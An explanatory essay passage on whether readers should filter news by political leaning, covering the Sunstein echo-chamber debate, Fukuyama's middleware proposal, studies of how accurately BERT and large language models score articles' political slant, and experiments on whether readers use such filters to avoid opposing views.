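Defenders of reader choice can easily answer most of this objection. An app could make thresholds expire, as Threads does with typed requests, or show a line saying "25 articles hidden today" with a link to them. Either change would leave the reader in charge and better informed. So forgetting is a strong objection to a silent, permanent filter but a much weaker one to filters in general.

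### The freedom to hear

Verity's founders call it patronising and anti-democratic for governments and companies to choose which facts and narratives readers can handle, and they consider "your freedom to hear" more important than a speaker's freedom to speak. They also argue that the truth is hard to establish. They point out that top physicists believed in the wrong theory of gravity for centuries, and argue that a corporate or government fact-checking committee would be in a worse position because it would also face politics and vested interests.

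Their second argument compares news to food. People eat better when they choose deliberately than when they grab whatever is nearest. Most feeds learn from impulsive clicks and serve more of the same, while a slider lets readers choose deliberately. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It proposes letting people instruct their feeds in plain language, so that the feeds reflect their conscious goals as well as their habits, along with a tool that would show them which topics and perspectives are missing from what they read.

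"Freedom to hear" is a strong reason to lift filters that other people impose, but an odd one for adding your own. Verity doesn't recommend hiding the other side. In its FAQs, it tells readers that they are more likely to persuade opponents whose arguments they understand, and that one-sided coverage gets boring. Sunstein could agree with nearly all of that, but he and Verity differ over whether giving people a slider and good advice about using it is enough.

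Pattis Blog's *Want Unbiased News?*, which the lawyer Norm Pattis wrote when the site was new, shows why the slider appeals to a tired reader. Pattis had given up *The New York Times* over its politics and was taking his daily walks in silence because he couldn't face more "discordant noise". For someone like him, the realistic alternative to filtered news may be hardly any news, so a critic who compares the slider with a broad and balanced diet is comparing it with something he wasn't going to read. Pattis raises the silo objection himself and answers that a reader can flip from left to right on the same topic to see what others are seeing, but this only helps readers who do flip.

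Filtering also protects people from abuse. Zuckerman and Brickman (2025), in *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, describe Tracy Chou, a software developer and activist whom Twitter users routinely harassed. Twitter let her block a person who sent her a death threat, but gave her no easy way to block everyone who had liked or retweeted it. So in 2018 she released Block Party, which did this in bulk. It would be unreasonable to tell her that democracy required her to keep reading the replies.

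But Block Party sorted people by their behavior. A leaning filter would have served her badly, because it would have hidden civil conservatives and let through any abuse from the left. Relief from hostility is a good reason to let readers filter, but a weak reason to let them filter by political leaning.

Zuckerman and Brickman also argue that a person who installs such a tool usually has no effect, good or bad, on anyone else using the platform. That seems right for blocking harassers, but it conflicts with Sunstein's view of news, because he thinks a citizen's cocoon harms the people who have to make laws with her.

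### Middleware and its difficulties

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and a working group at Stanford proposed giving users more choice through a new industry of *middleware*, software from independent companies that works on top of a platform and filters, ranks or labels what users see. Users would pick one or more providers and could switch later. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Daphne Keller (2021) gives the examples of browsing a family-friendly Facebook curated by Disney or adding a trusted publisher's fact-checks to Google News.

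The proposal is mainly about power. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) argues that Google, Facebook and Twitter could amplify or silence political voices on a scale that ought to trouble any supporter of liberal democracy, even those who, like him, were glad to see Donald Trump removed from the platforms in January 2021. He asked his critics how they would feel if a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch controlled Twitter, which Elon Musk bought the following year.

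Fukuyama's group considered other remedies and thought them worse. If a court broke up Facebook, one of the pieces would probably become as dominant as Facebook is now, because people join the network their friends are on. A rule requiring balance, like the one American broadcasters once had, would require someone to decide whether the claim that the 2020 election was stolen deserves equal time.

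He accepts that some people would use middleware to shut out opposing views. In a debate transcribed in Hendrix's *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (2021), he expects somebody to offer a "MAGA" service that amplifies everything Trump says, and he grants that middleware "will reinforce the filter bubbles". A few months earlier, he had written only that it might deepen polarisation for some. He argues that Americans have a constitutional right to say false and hurtful things, and that public policy should not try to eliminate such speech. It should instead stop giant platforms from artificially spreading it or quietly taking political posts down. He therefore agrees with much of what Sunstein says about the likely effect of filters, but disagrees about whether anyone has the legitimate authority to prevent it.

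It's less clear that Fukuyama was defending removal. By mid-2021 he thought only a light version of middleware was politically feasible, one that adds credibility labels and leaves the platforms to deal with pornography and violence. He wrote that whether middleware should also be able to block political content "needs much further thought".

His critics mostly wanted him to take the toxic content itself more seriously. Robert Faris and Joan Donovan (2021) supported giving users more control but thought he had defined the problem too narrowly. Nathalie Maréchal, then of the research group Ranking Digital Rights, said in the Hendrix debate that many companies could compete to rank posts because algorithms do most of that work. But deciding which posts break the rules takes huge amounts of skilled labour in many languages, and she suspected that a few large, closely supervised organisations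 would do it better.

Keller, a former Google lawyer who directs a platform regulation programme at Stanford, likes the idea but has done the most to explain why it might fail. She sees four problems: outsiders may not be able to process a platform's data fast enough, nobody has worked out how to pay the providers, curation is expensive, and friends' privacy is an obstacle.

Keller cites an earlier attempt at this kind of curation. In the early 2000s the Internet Content Rating Association planned to let people subscribe to block-lists from groups they trusted, such as their church. No groups came forward, because judging all that content was hard, thankless and unpaid. Providers could share basic facts, such as a translation of a viral song, through a common database. But Keller fears that the big platforms' verdicts would spread along with the facts, leaving users with many providers that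 all made the same judgments.

Keller illustrates the privacy problem with a cousin who posts breastfeeding photos and also posts that covid vaccines are a hoax, both visible only to friends. If the middleware company can see those posts, the cousin has lost control of her photos to a firm she never chose. If it can't, it misses the vaccine claim, and Keller estimates that on Facebook it might miss content from over 80 percent of users.

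A leaning filter for news avoids much of this. The outlets' articles are public, and a few thousand ratings cover most of them. An extension that checks web addresses on the reader's own computer doesn't have to send her cousin's posts to anyone. Money is still a problem, and some filters also depend on the platform's goodwill. Block Party lost its mass-blocking feature after Musk sharply raised the price of access to Twitter's data.

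Keller admitted in the Hendrix debate that she hadn't spent enough time on echo chambers, partly because she is a First Amendment lawyer and the law can't stop people from opting into lies online any more than it can when they choose cable channels or books. She worries more about the alternative, in which a few giant platforms suppress bad but legal speech. People who want this are asking companies to do what voters and courts have forbidden governments to do, and anyone who later gains a hold over a company, such as an autocrat who controls a lucrative market, could use that power too.

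### Whether many people want such a filter

At the same debate, Fukuyama asked why middleware didn't already exist if it was so desirable. He answered that nobody had a financial incentive to build it. For filters that exclude a political side, at least, other scholars would suggest the simpler explanation that not many people want them.

This reply to Sunstein is nearly as old as his argument. One response in Boston Review found that the most popular websites of March 2001, Yahoo, AOL and MSN, were full of articles that most visitors would never have selected. People who could have built a Daily Me were visiting sites that resembled a general newspaper. The reviewer in Nieman Reports' *Dangers Lie Beneath the Promise of the Internet* wondered whether people who personalised one site had stopped using general ones or used both.

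The media scholar Michael Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, disputes the premise that shared experience comes from shared news. He thinks much of it comes from everyday life, where he sees no general decline. Someone who filters conservative news out of an app can still work alongside conservative colleagues. Schudson calls Sunstein's concern "not misplaced" but "exaggerated".

The 2001 version of the argument is dated because feeds have replaced portals like AOL. The Cato Institute, drawing on a British study, sets out a version that doesn't depend on any particular site. It argues that critics should look at everything a person reads, watches and searches for, because people who seem to see only one side on one platform run into disagreement elsewhere. On this account, a filter in one app changes little for most people, and the few who want one-sided news can already get it from a partisan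 channel, so a threshold only saves them some effort.

Sunstein accepts more of this than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He writes that many people dislike echo chambers and that most online browsing happens on mainstream sites with no clear ideology. In an interview with Harvard Law School, he declined to say that people are more isolated from diverse views than they used to be. He says his central claims "are not empirical" and concern the kind of culture that suits a democracy.

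Sunstein's empirical answer is that a small group can matter a great deal. Republican members of Congress have told him that they would like to vote with the Democrats on some issues but would lose their jobs if they did, and he says Democrats talk the same way in private. Officials fear the most intense voters, so a minority who live among like-minded people could block a compromise that most people would accept. If that's right, the worry remains even if the average reader has a mixed diet of news. The critics can still reply that those voters were intense before they could filter their news with a slider.

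It is hard to learn how many people want one-sided news by asking them. In a survey that CJR cites, a majority of Americans said they would rather have news that doesn't take a side. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who founded the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, told CJR that people who say this mean "news I don't recognize as biased", which in practice is news that matches their own bias. She surely overstates this, since some of them must want unbiased news. But if she is right about many of them, one-sided filters could sell very well when marketed as balanced. A reader who thinks an outlet rated 2 is neutral will set her threshold at 3 and believe she is removing slant.

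Jamieson's remark weakens the claim that few readers want one-sided news, so far as that claim depends on what readers say. It also weakens the defence of choice, because a reader who misunderstands what she is choosing isn't following the deliberate news diet that Verity has in mind.

Removing slant can still leave a reader with false information. CJR objects that a story's truth depends on how closely it matches reality, not on how far it strays from other coverage. Suppose nine outlets from across the political spectrum repeat a wrong casualty figure from a ministry and a tenth prints the correct one. A reader who trusts whatever the whole spectrum agrees on will believe the wrong figure. Ground News shows factuality ratings for outlets only to paying readers, so most visitors see how the coverage divides politically but not which outlets are reliable.

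Verity has the same problem. When a controversy is about what happened, its editors treat as fact whatever opposing sources agree on, such as CNN and Fox News in a story about abortion. This rule is sensible for a newsroom that wants both sides to trust it, and opponents who agree are often right. But they can also be wrong together, as the physicists were about gravity. The makers of leaning scores could fairly reply that they never offered them as a measure of truth, but the labels make it easy for readers to mistake "centre" for "accurate".

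### Where the views part

Research can't settle whether citizens owe anyone their attention, but much of the rest of the dispute depends on facts, starting with whether the scores are accurate. The right to exclude right-leaning news is of little use if the software hides something else. There were early reasons to doubt the scores. When Pattis tried the sliders, he found a story from Infowars, which many people regard as far right, in the left-wing selection, and the liberal site Daily Kos in the right-wing one.

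It also matters whether people use filters to shut opponents out. Sunstein has much less reason to worry about sliders if most people switch between left and right, as Pattis did, but if they push the slider to one end and leave it there, Verity's advice has very little effect.

A threshold should be compared with what personalised feeds already show. If feeds have quietly removed most opposing news, a reader who sets her own threshold gains some control and loses little. If they haven't, her threshold removes news she currently sees.

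A reader's choice to exclude news by leaning harms other people only if narrower news changes what she thinks, how she votes or how she feels about the other party. If it changes none of these, Zuckerman and Brickman seem about right to treat the choice as a private decision with private effects. Sunstein would still say that she was less free, but his argument about Congress would fail.

Finally, Verity and Fukuyama's whole defence of filters assumes that the reader sets them. In practice a platform, a school or a government might set them for her, and the shift is easy to miss. One of Fukuyama's own examples in the Hendrix debate was a coalition of universities that would back a service to certify the academic credibility of websites, then require students and faculty on their servers to use it, so the students could not adjust the filter themselves.

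## How accurately software scores political leaning

Norm Pattis found Infowars on the left of the slider and Daily Kos on the right, and he could call both placements mistakes because neither site hides its politics. Most news is harder to place. For example, a business newspaper with a conservative reputation might report on a proposed carbon tax in an article that uses the term "climate crisis" throughout, quotes mostly manufacturers who expect to cut jobs, and takes no side.

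Software that goes by word choice would probably score the article 2, since left-leaning outlets use that phrase more. Software that weighs the positions in the article might score it 4, because of the manufacturers. Software that has learned that left-leaning outlets write more about climate could score it 2 on topic alone, and software that scores whole outlets would give it the newspaper's own 4. All four programs could be working as their makers intended, yet two would hide the article from a reader whose threshold is 3 and two would show it.

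Few toolmakers measure an article's lean separately from its topic. Wang and colleagues come closer than most with the Penn tool, but they define lean as how far an article aligns with the "viewpoints, policies, or concerns" of Republicans or Democrats. Including "concerns" means the topic can still affect the score, so a neutral report on border crossings could be scored as leaning Republican because Republicans are concerned about the issue.

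### How software arrives at a score

Samantha D'Alonzo and Max Tegmark's method needs no human ratings and came out of the research behind Verity. In *Machine-Learning Media Bias*, they took roughly a million articles from about a hundred newspapers and tried to infer which newspaper had published an article from its phrases alone.

If one paper prints "death tax" 70 times and another prints it 10 times in the same number of articles about inheritance, a reader who sees the phrase in an unsigned article from one of them can put the odds at seven to one that it came from the first. Counting many phrases across many papers produces a large table of frequencies. D'Alonzo and Tegmark looked for the few underlying dimensions that reproduce most of this table, so that papers with similar vocabularies end up close together. The two main ones were left–right and the establishment axis that Verity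 uses for its other slider. The method did not require anyone to rate the newspapers first, though people had to name the dimensions.

Scoring political leaning from phrases suits a newspaper's whole output on a topic, which contains thousands of phrases. A single article may contain only two or three phrases that indicate a political leaning.

A *classifier* learns from articles that already have labels, usually from AllSides. The software turns each article into a list of numbers, predicts left, centre or right, compares its prediction with the label, and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. After thousands of rounds it can label articles it has never seen. For years researchers usually started with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and retrained it for the task.

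A user can prompt a large language model without first training it. The user pastes in the article, describes the labels and asks for one of them. Verity's prompt supplies only the outlet's name.

### Learning the publisher

Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, with AllSides labels for political leaning, and deleted the names of authors and outlets from the text. They trained two versions of the language model BERT and tested both on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. When the training material included other articles from those 12 outlets, BERT matched 79.8 percent of the labels. When it included none, BERT matched 36.8 percent, which is worse than giving every article the most common label (41.7 percent).

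BERT had mostly learned to recognise publishers. In a side experiment, Baly and colleagues trained it to identify an article's outlet, and it picked the correct one out of 73 about 80 percent of the time. A model that can do this can score well on political leaning by matching each outlet's house style to its label, without learning anything about slant.

The researchers tried to stop BERT from judging articles by their outlet. They trained it on sets of three articles, two with the same leaning from different outlets and a third from the same outlet as the first but with a different leaning. The training pushed BERT to treat the two that shared a leaning as more alike. Accuracy on unfamiliar outlets rose to 51.4 percent. Adding the Twitter biographies of each outlet's followers raised it to 72 percent, but the biographies reached 62.7 percent without any article text, so the study's best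 model still relied largely on information about audiences.

The labels themselves contribute to this. Only 1,080 of the articles, about 3 percent, had a label that differed from their publisher's. Baly and colleagues took this as a sign that outlet labels are usually a fair guide to articles. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the same labels as inferred from the source. That explanation fits better with the judgments of the human annotators, who found many centrist articles in Fox News, the New York Times and HuffPost. If the labels were inferred this way, a model that rates a dry Fox report on a budget vote as "centre" will often be marked wrong. Most later tests have also used AllSides labels, so low scores in them may be partly due to errors in the labels.

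Labels that come from the publisher can be even worse. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) ran a good detector of political text on a widely available news collection that labels every article with its outlet's leaning. The detector classed only a third of the articles as political, and when they checked the rest, most had nothing to do with politics. A classifier trained on that collection would learn what non-political stories from left-wing and right-wing outlets look like.

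### Unfamiliar text

Volf and Simko mainly asked whether a classifier that does well on one kind of text still works on another. They gathered 12 datasets, including news articles, politicians' tweets, podcast descriptions and statements written by GPT-4. When they trained on several datasets at once, they left out two that overlapped heavily with others.

They reported results as an F1 score, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the articles labelled "left", say, that really are left. *Recall* is the share of the truly left articles that the software finds. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

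$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If software labels three articles left and all three labels are correct, its precision is 1. But if the set contains 30 left articles, its recall is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18. The *macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each label.

Researchers trained four basic models on up to 2,000 texts from one three-label dataset at a time. The best model averaged 81.1 out of 100 on the dataset it was trained on and 46.4 on the others. Random guessing would get about 33. Scores on datasets left out of training improved when the researchers trained on nearly all the datasets together and tested on the one held back. The same model, better tuned, averaged 64.1 on the held-back dataset, and a larger one averaged 66.2.

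Some of that drop is to be expected, since a senator's tweet and a newspaper report have little in common. But scores also fell on news. The two models scored 63 and 64 when the researchers held back Baly and colleagues' articles, and both scored about 42 when the held-back set was Qbias, a collection of news texts averaging 66 words.

Deciding whether a text is political, as a topic control does, turned out to be much easier than scoring its leaning. The best existing model was correct on 90.4 percent of a mixed collection of texts. But that collection included restaurant reviews and film summaries, so the result doesn't show how well software would classify the borderline posts that gave Instagram trouble.

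### What language models add

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, gave GPT-4o full articles from Baly and colleagues' collection and a short definition of each label. Without any training on the labels, GPT-4o matched them 62 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 matched them 40 percent of the time. Most additional instructions lowered accuracy. A long list of signs of bias brought GPT-4o down to 59 percent, and asking it to criticise its own answer brought it down to 51 percent. Information about publishers again helped more than advice on how to read. A list of outlets that usually lean each way was the only addition that improved accuracy, raising it to 68 percent.

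On a newer set, the researchers gave GPT-4o only a summary or first paragraph, averaging 77 words, and it was between 41 and 45 percent accurate. An aggregator that holds only headlines and extracts would have about as little text to work from.

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested nine language models on 12,000 articles from Baly and colleagues' collection, with equal numbers from left, centre and right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 48 percent, just ahead of GPT-5 at 47.5, and the weakest model, Ministral 3, did no better than chance. GPT-5 did noticeably worse than the older GPT-4o had in another team's test on articles from the same collection. The two teams used different prompts and samples, which also affect the scores, so these figures can't rank the models. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

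The commercial models made the same kind of mistake, labelling far too many articles "centre". Kennedy and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models favour cautious answers. Another possible explanation is that the correct labels were based on publishers' ratings, while a model that judges only the text will find many moderate articles in partisan outlets. Two trained researchers on Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues' team also labelled more articles "centre" than the publishers' ratings implied.

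Ceron and colleagues' test helps to separate the two explanations because each of its articles, which came from the 94 most visited US news sites of 2019, had its own human label. Two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, working together, reached a macro-F1 of 0.73, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 0.46 against the AllSides labels. This suggests the labels explain much of the poor results, although the articles and models also differed. The pair still tended to rate articles as neutral. It correctly identified 86 percent of the neutral articles, 75 percent of the right-leaning ones and only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones.

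Language models identify political slant much better when it is deliberate. In a second experiment, Kennedy and colleagues had models write summaries with a left-wing or right-wing slant, then had Gemini 3 Pro label them. Gemini labelled 95 percent of Grok 4's left-slanted summaries as left and 83 percent of its right-slanted ones as right. When the models were told only to be faithful to the article, Gemini's label matched the article's AllSides label 44 percent of the time at best. A filter might therefore work decently on campaign material but poorly on ordinary reporting, which is most of what a news app carries.

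### Mean absolute error

Verity's prompt beat its earlier method on mean absolute error. For $N$ outlets with reference scores $y_i$ and predicted scores $\hat{y}_i$, the formula is

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

If AllSides-style ratings place three outlets at 1, 3 and 5 and the software scores them 2, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, so the mean absolute error is 1. Scoring a left-wing outlet as right-wing raises this error more than scoring it as centrist, but both mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount.

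An error figure is hard to interpret without its scale. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a scale where left was 0, centre 1 and right 2, and found an error of 0.42. The same relative error on Verity's scale from 1 to 5 would be 0.84. Verity's FAQs don't give an error figure.

An average error does not show how the mistakes are spread across outlets. An average error of 0.4 points could mean that 40 outlets in every 100 are off by one point, or that ten are off by four.

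Verity calls its reference ratings, from AllSides and the Swiss Policy Research Media Navigator, "ground truths". AllSides ratings are judgements too, so a close match shows only that the software can reproduce those judgements. AllSides publishes its ratings online, so GPT-4.1 was probably trained on many of them and may be repeating memorised ratings when it scores an outlet.

Checking one language model against another has a similar weakness. Kennedy and colleagues found that the commercial models, apart from DeepSeek, largely agreed with one another, though none agreed more than weakly with the AllSides labels. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, also warn that different models often make highly correlated errors. If three models all label an article "centre", their agreement may be little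 more evidence than one model's label.

A low error against AllSides is still useful to a reader who trusts AllSides and wants its judgement extended to outlets it hasn't rated.

### Where human raters disagree

Human raters set a limit on how accurate a score can be, and how well they agree depends a lot on who they are. In a study by Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, two trained researchers separately labelled 60 extracts and agreed on 92 percent. When 124 people recruited online labelled the same extracts, about six to each, their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They matched the publisher's label 47 percent of the time, and GPT-4o matched it 49 percent of the time. The participants' own politics didn't significantly predict their labels, so partisanship can't fully explain the disagreement. Many extracts were probably too short or too bland to classify.

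Agreement also varies by subject. Ceron and colleagues had two annotators read 200 documents and mark whether each one supported or opposed certain policies. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts matches that would happen by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the annotators agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. If they agree on 80 percent of documents and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.6. The annotators' actual kappa was 0.89 for environmental protection, 0.80 for restrictions on migration and only 0.48 for restrictive financial policy.

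People can tell quite reliably whether a text favours more environmental protection. Deciding whether that makes the text left-wing is a separate step, for which Ceron and colleagues used a rule that converted each policy position into left or right. Such a rule is reasonable for an editorial that demands a carbon tax, but it doesn't apply to a report that last summer was the hottest on record, which takes no position on any policy. A classifier trained on outlet labels might still call the report left-leaning, because science coverage is more common in left and centre outlets. Baly and colleagues chose articles that covered each topic from several sides, partly to stop a model from inferring an article's leaning from its topic.

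Language models have a related weakness. They give too much weight to how warmly an article treats its topics. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, used Llama 3.3 to score this warmth in 9,830 AllSides articles, then estimated how much it shifted each article's political label. Favourable coverage of Donald Trump moved labels to the right, and favourable coverage of healthcare moved them to the left, whether AllSides staff or a language model assigned them. The models' labels moved more than the human ones. On a scale where left is 0 and right is 2, going from fairly cold to fairly warm coverage of Trump moved the human label by 0.14, GPT-4o mini's by 0.26 and Llama's by 0.32.

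A plain report of a good poll for Trump could therefore end up on the wrong side of a threshold because the news was good for him. The human estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect, and Llama supplied both the warmth scores and one set of labels, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. Training GPT-4o mini further on AllSides labels reduced its shift to 0.16 and raised its macro-F1 from 50 to 72. Some of that gain may come from the model recognising publishers, as BERT did.

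### American scales abroad

Almost all of these tests used American news. Volf and Simko say their labels, which roughly equate left with Democrats and right with Republicans, don't carry over well to other countries. In Britain, both main parties supported arming Ukraine, so it isn't clear what a left-wing or right-wing BBC report on the war would look like.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored about 22,000 BBC and Guardian articles from 2020 to 2024 in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*. The articles dealt with Russia and Ukraine or with Israel, Hamas and the Palestinians. Three models labelled each article, and the researchers averaged the labels, counting left as −1, centre as 0 and right as +1.

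| Coverage | BERT | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, Israel–Hamas | +0.35 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Guardian, Israel–Hamas | +0.12 | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| BBC, Russia–Ukraine | +0.21 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| Guardian, Russia–Ukraine | +0.03 | −0.11 | −0.39 |

Different models rated the BBC's coverage of Israel and Hamas as right-leaning, left-leaning or close to neutral. After the war began, BERT labelled 46 percent of the BBC's articles on the conflict right-leaning, DeepSeek 16.5 percent and Gemini 4.5 percent. A reader who hid right-leaning articles would lose about ten times as many with BERT as with Gemini.

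Chandra and colleagues had no human labels, so they can't show which model was most accurate. They gave Gemini and DeepSeek no definition of left or right, so that each would apply its own. Their BERT model was already trained. Volf and Simko tested what appears to be the same model, and they list Baly and colleagues' American articles as its training data. The model may therefore have classified British war reporting by how closely it resembled articles from American publishers.

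### Averages, labels and removal

In the same table, all three models placed the Guardian to the left of the BBC on both conflicts. On Israel and Hamas, the gap between the outlets was 0.23 for BERT, 0.20 for Gemini and 0.26 for DeepSeek. These gaps were similar even though the models placed the centre differently. The models were less consistent on change over time. After the Israel–Hamas war began, BERT's average for the two outlets moved right, while the other two models' averages moved slightly left.

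Having people check a random sample of articles can make a model's averages more accurate. Suppose a model labels 10,000 articles and calls 20 percent of them right-leaning. People then check 500 at random. The model also called 20 percent of those right-leaning, but the checkers put the figure at 26 percent. Adding the six-point difference to the model's overall figure gives a corrected estimate of 26 percent for the whole collection, using 500 human labels instead of 10,000.

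Gao and colleagues refine this idea. They are more likely to ask people to label an article when its human label is hard to predict, then give less weight to articles that were more likely to be chosen, so that the selection doesn't distort the average. The correction works even if the model is biased. In a test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. They also tested it on AllSides articles. The method estimates what human raters would say on average, which is what a tool like the Penn one needs, but it doesn't correct the labels on individual articles.

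Labels on single articles are riskier. A wrong label leaves the article available to read, but readers may judge the article by its label. In a study by Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 124 participants each labelled three extracts on their own, then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and chose again. Those who saw a one-sentence explanation changed 14 of 186 answers, and those who saw three bullet points changed 37 of 186. Where GPT-4o's label differed from the publisher's, the share of participants' answers that matched the publisher's label fell from 26 to 18 percent. Participants' confidence rose by about the same amount whether or not GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's.

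The study had no group that answered twice without help, so a second look may account for some of the extra confidence. The longer explanations also came with different labels for eight of the 60 articles, because GPT-4o changed its answers when asked to explain more. Agreement among participants rose from 0.18 to 0.28 after they saw its output. If a company asked its users whether its labels seemed correct, the labels would already have persuaded some of them.

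Removing individual articles requires more accuracy than any other use of a score, and even the best of these results isn't good enough to justify doing it out of the reader's sight. Of the articles that Ceron and colleagues' pair of models called right-leaning, human raters had classified a fifth differently, and the pair missed a quarter of the articles that the raters considered right-leaning. A conservative who used the pair to hide left-leaning news would still see about 40 percent of it. These figures come from a sample of American articles with plenty of both left-leaning and right-leaning news. In a feed with less opposing news, a larger share of the hidden articles would be hidden wrongly. A reader who still wants removal would be better off with a list of publishers. It would hide some articles that don't lean the way their publisher does, but she could read the list and cross off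 any publisher she thought didn't belong.

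## Whether readers use filters to shut out opposing news

An editable list of publishers will narrow a reader's news only if she removes those on the other political side and keeps them off. Much of Sunstein's worry depends on how many readers would do that.

### Experiments with adjustable news sites

Ivan Dylko argues that software now screens out opposing views that people once had to avoid on their own. He tested part of that idea with Igor Dolgov, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, and four colleagues. They surveyed about 600 students on their politics and issues such as healthcare and taxes, according to Newswise's *Research Shows Technology May Help Speed Political Polarization*. A month later they asked the same students for their opinion of a new political news site, without telling them the two studies were connected. Ninety-three took part, according to Pacific Standard's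 *Another Way Facebook and Google May Be Undermining Democracy*.

Each student spent five minutes on one of four versions of the site, which carried liberal and conservative articles:

- On the fixed version, nobody could change anything.
- On the reader-set version, students could choose the ideology of their sources.
- On the system-set version, the researchers had already selected articles to match each student's survey answers, and didn't tell the students.
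- On the mixed version, the researchers had made the same kind of selection, but students could change it.

University at Buffalo's *Study finds customized content on political websites hurts democracy* (2017) describes a study in which researchers recorded what students clicked and how long they read. Students who had either kind of customisation read more that agreed with their views and less that didn't. The automatic kind had the stronger effect, and customisation affected moderates' reading more than strong partisans'.

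Dylko and his colleagues think the automatic version had a larger effect because people like to see themselves as fair-minded. That is hard to do while deliberately hiding the other side, so they look at an opposing article now and then. They avoid this discomfort when a filter works without their noticing.

That may be right, but the same result could arise because some students ignored the manual filter. Suppose each student would open two opposing articles on the fixed site. If the automatic version hides all such articles, everyone who gets it opens none. If half the students on the reader-set site hide them and the rest ignore the setting, the average there is one. The automatic filter then appears to have twice the effect, although the students who used the manual one shut out just as much.

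The result for moderates also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers suspect that strong partisans know the issues well enough to rebut the other side, and so have less need for a filter. Another possibility is that strong partisans open so little opposing news on any site that a filter can hardly reduce it further.

The groups were small. If the students were split evenly among the four versions, each group had about 23, and only some of those were moderates. All the students came from one university, and five minutes is a very short time to study a setting that people might leave on for years. Dolgov said the team wanted to follow up with students at two universities, who would use a working site for much longer.

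In a second paper, *Impact of Customizability Technology on Political Polarization*, Dylko, Dolgov and colleagues (2018) report that giving users control weakened the link between automatic customisation and selective exposure. People who could adjust a site that had been automatically sorted for them read a less one-sided mix of news than people who couldn't. Dolgov had sounded more pessimistic in the Newswise release. He said that earlier research had found people using such controls to look for other opinions, whereas his students might seek out one or two but mostly customised away from them. The two accounts are compatible, since one or two articles could be a fair share of what a student read in five minutes of browsing.

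Whether reader control seems good or bad depends on what it replaces. Students read more narrowly on the adjustable site than on a site with no filter, but less narrowly than on one that filtered in secret. Sunstein tends to compare sliders with a general newspaper, while Verity compares them with a platform's hidden choices, which is one reason they can disagree about similar evidence.

Dylko's team would prefer sites to drop customisation by ideology. Failing that, they suggest making readers choose the filter again on every visit, because having to hide opposing views each time would bring the discomfort back. This is a stricter version of the expiring threshold, and it would probably annoy the readers it was meant to help.

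### Seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement

Selective exposure covers both seeking out news one agrees with and avoiding news one disagrees with. R. Kelly Garrett, a communication researcher, argued in 2009 that these two habits should be distinguished. Someone who reads two liberal columns every morning may have no objection to a conservative one.

The invented example of the woman with the news app shows how to tell seeking agreement from avoiding opposing news. Before she set her threshold, she would have opened eight of the 40 left-leaning articles, three of the 35 from the centre and one of the 25 that lean right. At the rate she opened centrist articles, she would have opened between three and four from the left and about two from the right. She therefore opened nearly five more than that from the left, her own side, and about one fewer from the right. Twelve clicks are too few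 to prove anything about her, but a similar pattern over several months would suggest that she mostly seeks agreement.

A threshold suits readers who want to avoid opposing news, because it removes opposing articles and, unless the app refills the page, adds nothing from the reader's own side. Readers who only want more agreement would do better with a ranking that moves their own side up, or with a subscription to a paper they like. If most selective exposure comes from seeking agreement, one-sided reading could be very common even if few people felt a need to hide the other side.

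Dylko's experiment can't easily separate avoiding opposing news from preferring agreeable news. Every student had the same five minutes, so each extra minute on an agreeable article left one less for everything else. Fewer students would have read opposing news even if none had meant to avoid it.

Sean Munson and Paul Resnick found that readers differ in how much opposing news they want, so a mix that pleases one reader can irritate another. Averages can hide these differences. If half of all readers used a slider to cut the opposing news they read by 50%, and the other half used it to read 50% more, the average would not change, and a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that sliders have no effect.

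In 2012 Munson built Balancer, a free Chrome extension for people who might want news from both sides. According to the University of Washington announcement *Browser plugin helps people balance their political news reading habits* (2012), Balancer used earlier studies and existing bias ratings to place more than 10,000 news sites and sections of sites on a scale from far left to far right. It tracked what a person read for a month, then displayed a cartoon tightrope walker holding a pole with a red block at one end and a blue block at the other. If the person's reading leaned one way, the pole tilted and the walker looked increasingly distressed. The extension also suggested popular sites from the other side.

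Munson was surprised by how slanted his own reading was. That is a small point in favour of leaning scores, which can show people a habit they hadn't noticed. But only a few dozen people were using Balancer that September, and people who install a program to correct their reading are already worried about it. The same self-selection affects any tool that readers choose for themselves.

### What readers say they want

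The Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?*, part of its 2026 survey of news audiences around the world, reports that 45 percent of respondents prefer sources without a particular point of view, 22 percent prefer sources that share their own, and 15 percent prefer sources that challenge it. The other 18 percent presumably did not know or did not answer.

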